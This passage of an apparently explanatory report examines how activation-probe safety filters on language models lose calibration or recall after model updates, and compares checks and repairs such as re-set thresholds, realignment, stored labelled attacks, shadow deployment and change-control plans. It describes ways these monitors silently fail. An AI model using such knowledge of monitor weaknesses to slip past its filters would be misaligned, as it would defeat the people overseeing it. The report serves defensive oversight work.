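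Duan also reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate, with the threshold reset for each updated model. For the high-stakes probes, recall fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points, although AUROC fell by a median of only 0.014. Moving the threshold therefore cannot fully restore performance. These recall figures are noisy because each test had at most about 150 benign prompts, so the 1% threshold depended on one or two of them.

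The 2,520 tests in Duan's study also provide less evidence than 2,520 independent tests would, because they come from 84 combinations of model, probe and update, each measured at six layers with five versions of the probe. A developer would use only a good layer, as Shire and Kim did. They found larger falls in AUROC, up to 0.106, at other layers, so the choice of layer may explain part of the difference between the studies. Their fine-tuned models still showed smaller falls than Duan's, and they couldn't identify the reason.

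Duan is the better guide to when a probe needs retraining, since that depends on ranking. Shire and Kim's results show that a probe can rank well enough to avoid retraining and still have a threshold that no longer does what the developer set it to do.

### Checking the false-positive rate

A developer who keeps the benign calibration prompts can run them through the updated model and recalculate their scores. Shire and Kim estimate the new false-positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of those scores:

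estimated false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((threshold − mean) / standard deviation)

If an update moved the benign scores in the running example to a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.1, the estimate would be 1 − Φ(1.66) = 4.8%. The check raises an alarm if this estimate is at least double or at most half the old model's estimate.

They compared this check with three others on 156 thresholds, one for each layer they had tested in the first phase. The first, based on Duan's criteria, raises an alarm if AUROC falls by 0.05 or ends below 0.70. The second counts how many stored benign prompts pass the threshold before and after the update. The third, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, tests for any change in the distribution of benign scores.

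| Check | Damaged thresholds detected | Undamaged thresholds cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 92% | 90% |
| Direct count | 94% | 89% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 97% | 54% |

The AUROC rule missed nearly all the invalid thresholds, as expected from the geometry. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged almost half of the valid ones, because many changes in the distribution don't affect the part near the threshold.

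The estimate and the direct count did about equally well. The count suits a developer with plenty of prompts because it needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. But with 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the count depends on about ten of them, while the estimate uses all 1,000. Neither method was perfect, and the percentages could be quite different for other models because the 156 thresholds come from only seven updates.

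Duan also built a model to predict which probes will lose AUROC before anyone tests them. Duan presents it as a way to order the checks rather than replace them, which could help a company with hundreds of probes. But the model predicts falls in AUROC, so it would not have identified Shire and Kim's damaged thresholds.

### Re-setting the threshold

The simplest repair is to choose a new threshold from the benign prompts' new scores. In the nine first-phase comparisons, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It required running 1,000 stored prompts through the updated model once, with no new labels. A developer who needs a guarantee for a single threshold should use the stricter order-statistic method on the new scores.

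Re-setting the threshold after a model update doesn't restore recall. With the Mistral chat model, recall on one dataset was 71% before the update and 63% after Shire and Kim re-set the threshold. AUROC fell by less than 0.004. A developer who had only benign prompts to test with would have seen the false-positive rate back at 1% and concluded the filter was repaired.

The benign prompts also have to resemble current traffic. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of systems that detect intruders on computer networks, warns that a threshold set on benign validation data may not produce a stable number of false alarms. If a company's users have changed since it collected its prompts, the new threshold will suit the earlier users and may be wrong for the current ones. Contaminated reference data can also make the new threshold wrong, so the stored prompts need as much protection as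 the filter itself.

Using live traffic would keep the prompts current. The developer records the share of recent requests that the filter flagged and picks the new threshold that flags the same share. Shire and Kim found that this works well if the prevalence of harmful prompts stays the same. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic at the time of the update, the false-positive rate dropped to between 12% and 31% of its target, and recall to between 21% and 32%. The filter became more permissive because the extra attacks had used up the fixed share of flags.

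Keeping the share of flagged cases fixed can also hide poor ranking. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, studied classifiers that detect malicious Android apps and refer uncertain cases to human analysts. Every month, they reset the referral threshold to match the number of cases analysts could handle, using unlabelled scores from the previous six months. For most of the classifiers, removing the uncertain cases lowered F1 on the rest, so analysts were getting the planned number of cases but often the wrong ones.

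**Realignment** changes the probe's inputs instead of its threshold. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a map from the new states back to the old ones. The old probe then runs on the mapped states. In Duan's tests, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered only half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70, but the probes for harmful requests and personal information returned almost exactly to their original levels.

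Shire and Kim got a less encouraging result for thresholds. Realigned probes kept their AUROC, but with one method of fitting the map, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine first-phase comparisons. With another method, it missed in six of the nine. Realignment can therefore restore a probe's ranking, but a developer who uses it still has to measure the false-positive rate and probably re-set the threshold.

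### Finding lost recall

To measure recall, developers need labelled harmful prompts that they didn't use to train the probe. They can reuse these prompts to detect damage from an update by running them through the updated model. They should count misses separately for each kind of harm, because an update can make the probe miss more prompts of one kind while barely changing overall recall.

Shire and Kim tested this by altering models so that one category of harmful prompt got lower scores. They kept 47 to 99 labelled prompts for each of three categories. These prompts revealed the problem in all eight models where the strongest alteration had cut recall in the category by at least 10 percentage points, even after the threshold was re-set. In some of those models, neither the AUROC rule nor the benign check had detected it. Shire and Kim designed the labelled-prompt check after seeing the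 results, so it needs a new test. It also gave only a rough estimate of the loss, since a measured recall of 50% on 47 prompts has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Stored attacks can show that an update has made the filter worse at catching known attacks. To find out whether the filter catches the attacks people are using now, the developer needs new ones from hired testers or confirmed incidents.

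Stored prompts differ from what real users send, so the developer can also use shadow deployment, running the updated model and its filter silently on live traffic, as Anthropic did before reporting its 0.05% flag rate. If the developer scores the same requests with the old model and filter, any difference in flags comes from the update and not from a change in traffic. Reviewers can then label a sample of the requests on which the two versions disagree. This review doesn't cover requests that neither version flagged, so it can't find attacks that both miss.

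After launch, monitoring the flag rate takes little effort and would catch sudden failures in either direction. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the update between the two Mistral chat models would have cut total flags from about 10,700 per million requests to about 900, a drop that would be easy to notice. But the flag rate would barely change if only the scores of harmful requests fell, because those requests are so rare.

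A developer who checks such a chart often enough will eventually see a false warning. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of one and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses a method that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set limit, however long the monitoring lasts. The method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the error rate since launch exceeds an upper bound on the error rate before launch, and it makes the bounds wide enough to meet that limit. It assumes independent cases and requires a measured error for each one, so someone has to supply labels or an acceptable substitute.

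Risk control is a method for choosing the threshold so that a stated error rate stays below a limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes two versions for monitors of language models. One keeps the error rate below the limit on average over the calibration sets that a developer might have drawn. The other keeps it below the limit for all but a small share of those sets, which requires a more cautious threshold and usually more data. Both require labelled calibration cases from the same distribution as the cases in use. Scores from the old model don't meet that condition after an update. A fresh labelled sample, scored by the new model, can meet it for benign traffic, but not for future attacks.

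### How long an acceptance should last

These checks help only if someone remembers to run them, so an acceptance can state the conditions under which it holds, such as the model version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the format in which the model receives a conversation. If any of these changes, the acceptance lapses until someone repeats the checks. The prompt and format are included because they changed together with the model in three of Shire and Kim's comparisons, and in two of those the threshold's false-positive rate at least doubled.

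An expiry date is also useful, because attacks change between updates. Herzog and colleagues followed their malware classifiers for 30 months, retraining them monthly on newly labelled apps. Every method's F1 declined on their main dataset, but the decline was mild on another dataset and absent on two more, so there is no basis for a universal expiry period. A developer could start with a short period and extend it if tests with new attacks keep giving the same results.

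### Agreeing on the criteria in advance

Regulators of medical devices face the same problem whenever a manufacturer retrains its software. Reviewing every update from the beginning would be slow, but one approval can't cover whatever the software later becomes. The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews together with the original device. The current guidance dates from August 2025 and replaced the December 2024 issue. According to the FDA, a plan has three parts:

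- A description of the planned modifications.
- The method for developing, validating and implementing them.
- An assessment of their impact, including benefits and risks.

The second part, the modification protocol, contains most of what matters for a threshold. It covers how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains that the performance tests use acceptance criteria set beforehand. If an update is in the plan and passes those tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. The update must also stay within the device's intended use (Healthcare Dive).

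The guidance gives the example of an intensive-care alarm retrained to give fewer false alarms. StarFish Medical, a medical device design company, explains that the alarm's sensitivity must stay within a preset non-inferiority margin. The manufacturer therefore has to show, with stated confidence, that the new version isn't worse than the old one by more than that margin. If both versions have a true sensitivity of 90% and the margin is 5 percentage points, the manufacturer would need about 450 confirmed cases for each version to have an 80% chance of showing this at 95% confidence, assuming it tested them on different patients. Testing both versions on the same patients usually takes fewer cases.

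A margin of this kind lets losses accumulate if each update is compared only with the one before. Five updates that each lose 2 points of sensitivity would all pass a 3-point margin, yet the last version would be 10 points worse than the one the regulator approved. Each update should therefore be compared with the original version, or the plan should set a fixed minimum for performance.

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. Of those 43, 83% reported a modification protocol. The study's researchers think unidentified barriers are discouraging manufacturers, so there is still little experience of how well the plans work. The guidance on the plans isn't legally binding.

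The developer of a safety filter could adopt the same structure without a regulator. The plan would list the stored prompts, the acceptable range for the false-positive rate, the largest acceptable loss of recall in each harm category, and what happens if an update fails. It would also specify when resetting the threshold is enough and when the probe needs retraining.

An update is harder to handle when the filter's developer didn't plan it. A company that builds on another company's model may learn of a change only when it arrives. The FDA raised this problem in August 2026 in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own, but the FDA's paper sets no requirements.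 Until rules exist, a developer can ask the supplier for a fixed model version and advance notice of its replacement, which leaves time to run the checks before the supplier withdraws the old version. An activation probe also needs access to the new model's internal states, so a developer can't use one if the supplier offers only text output.
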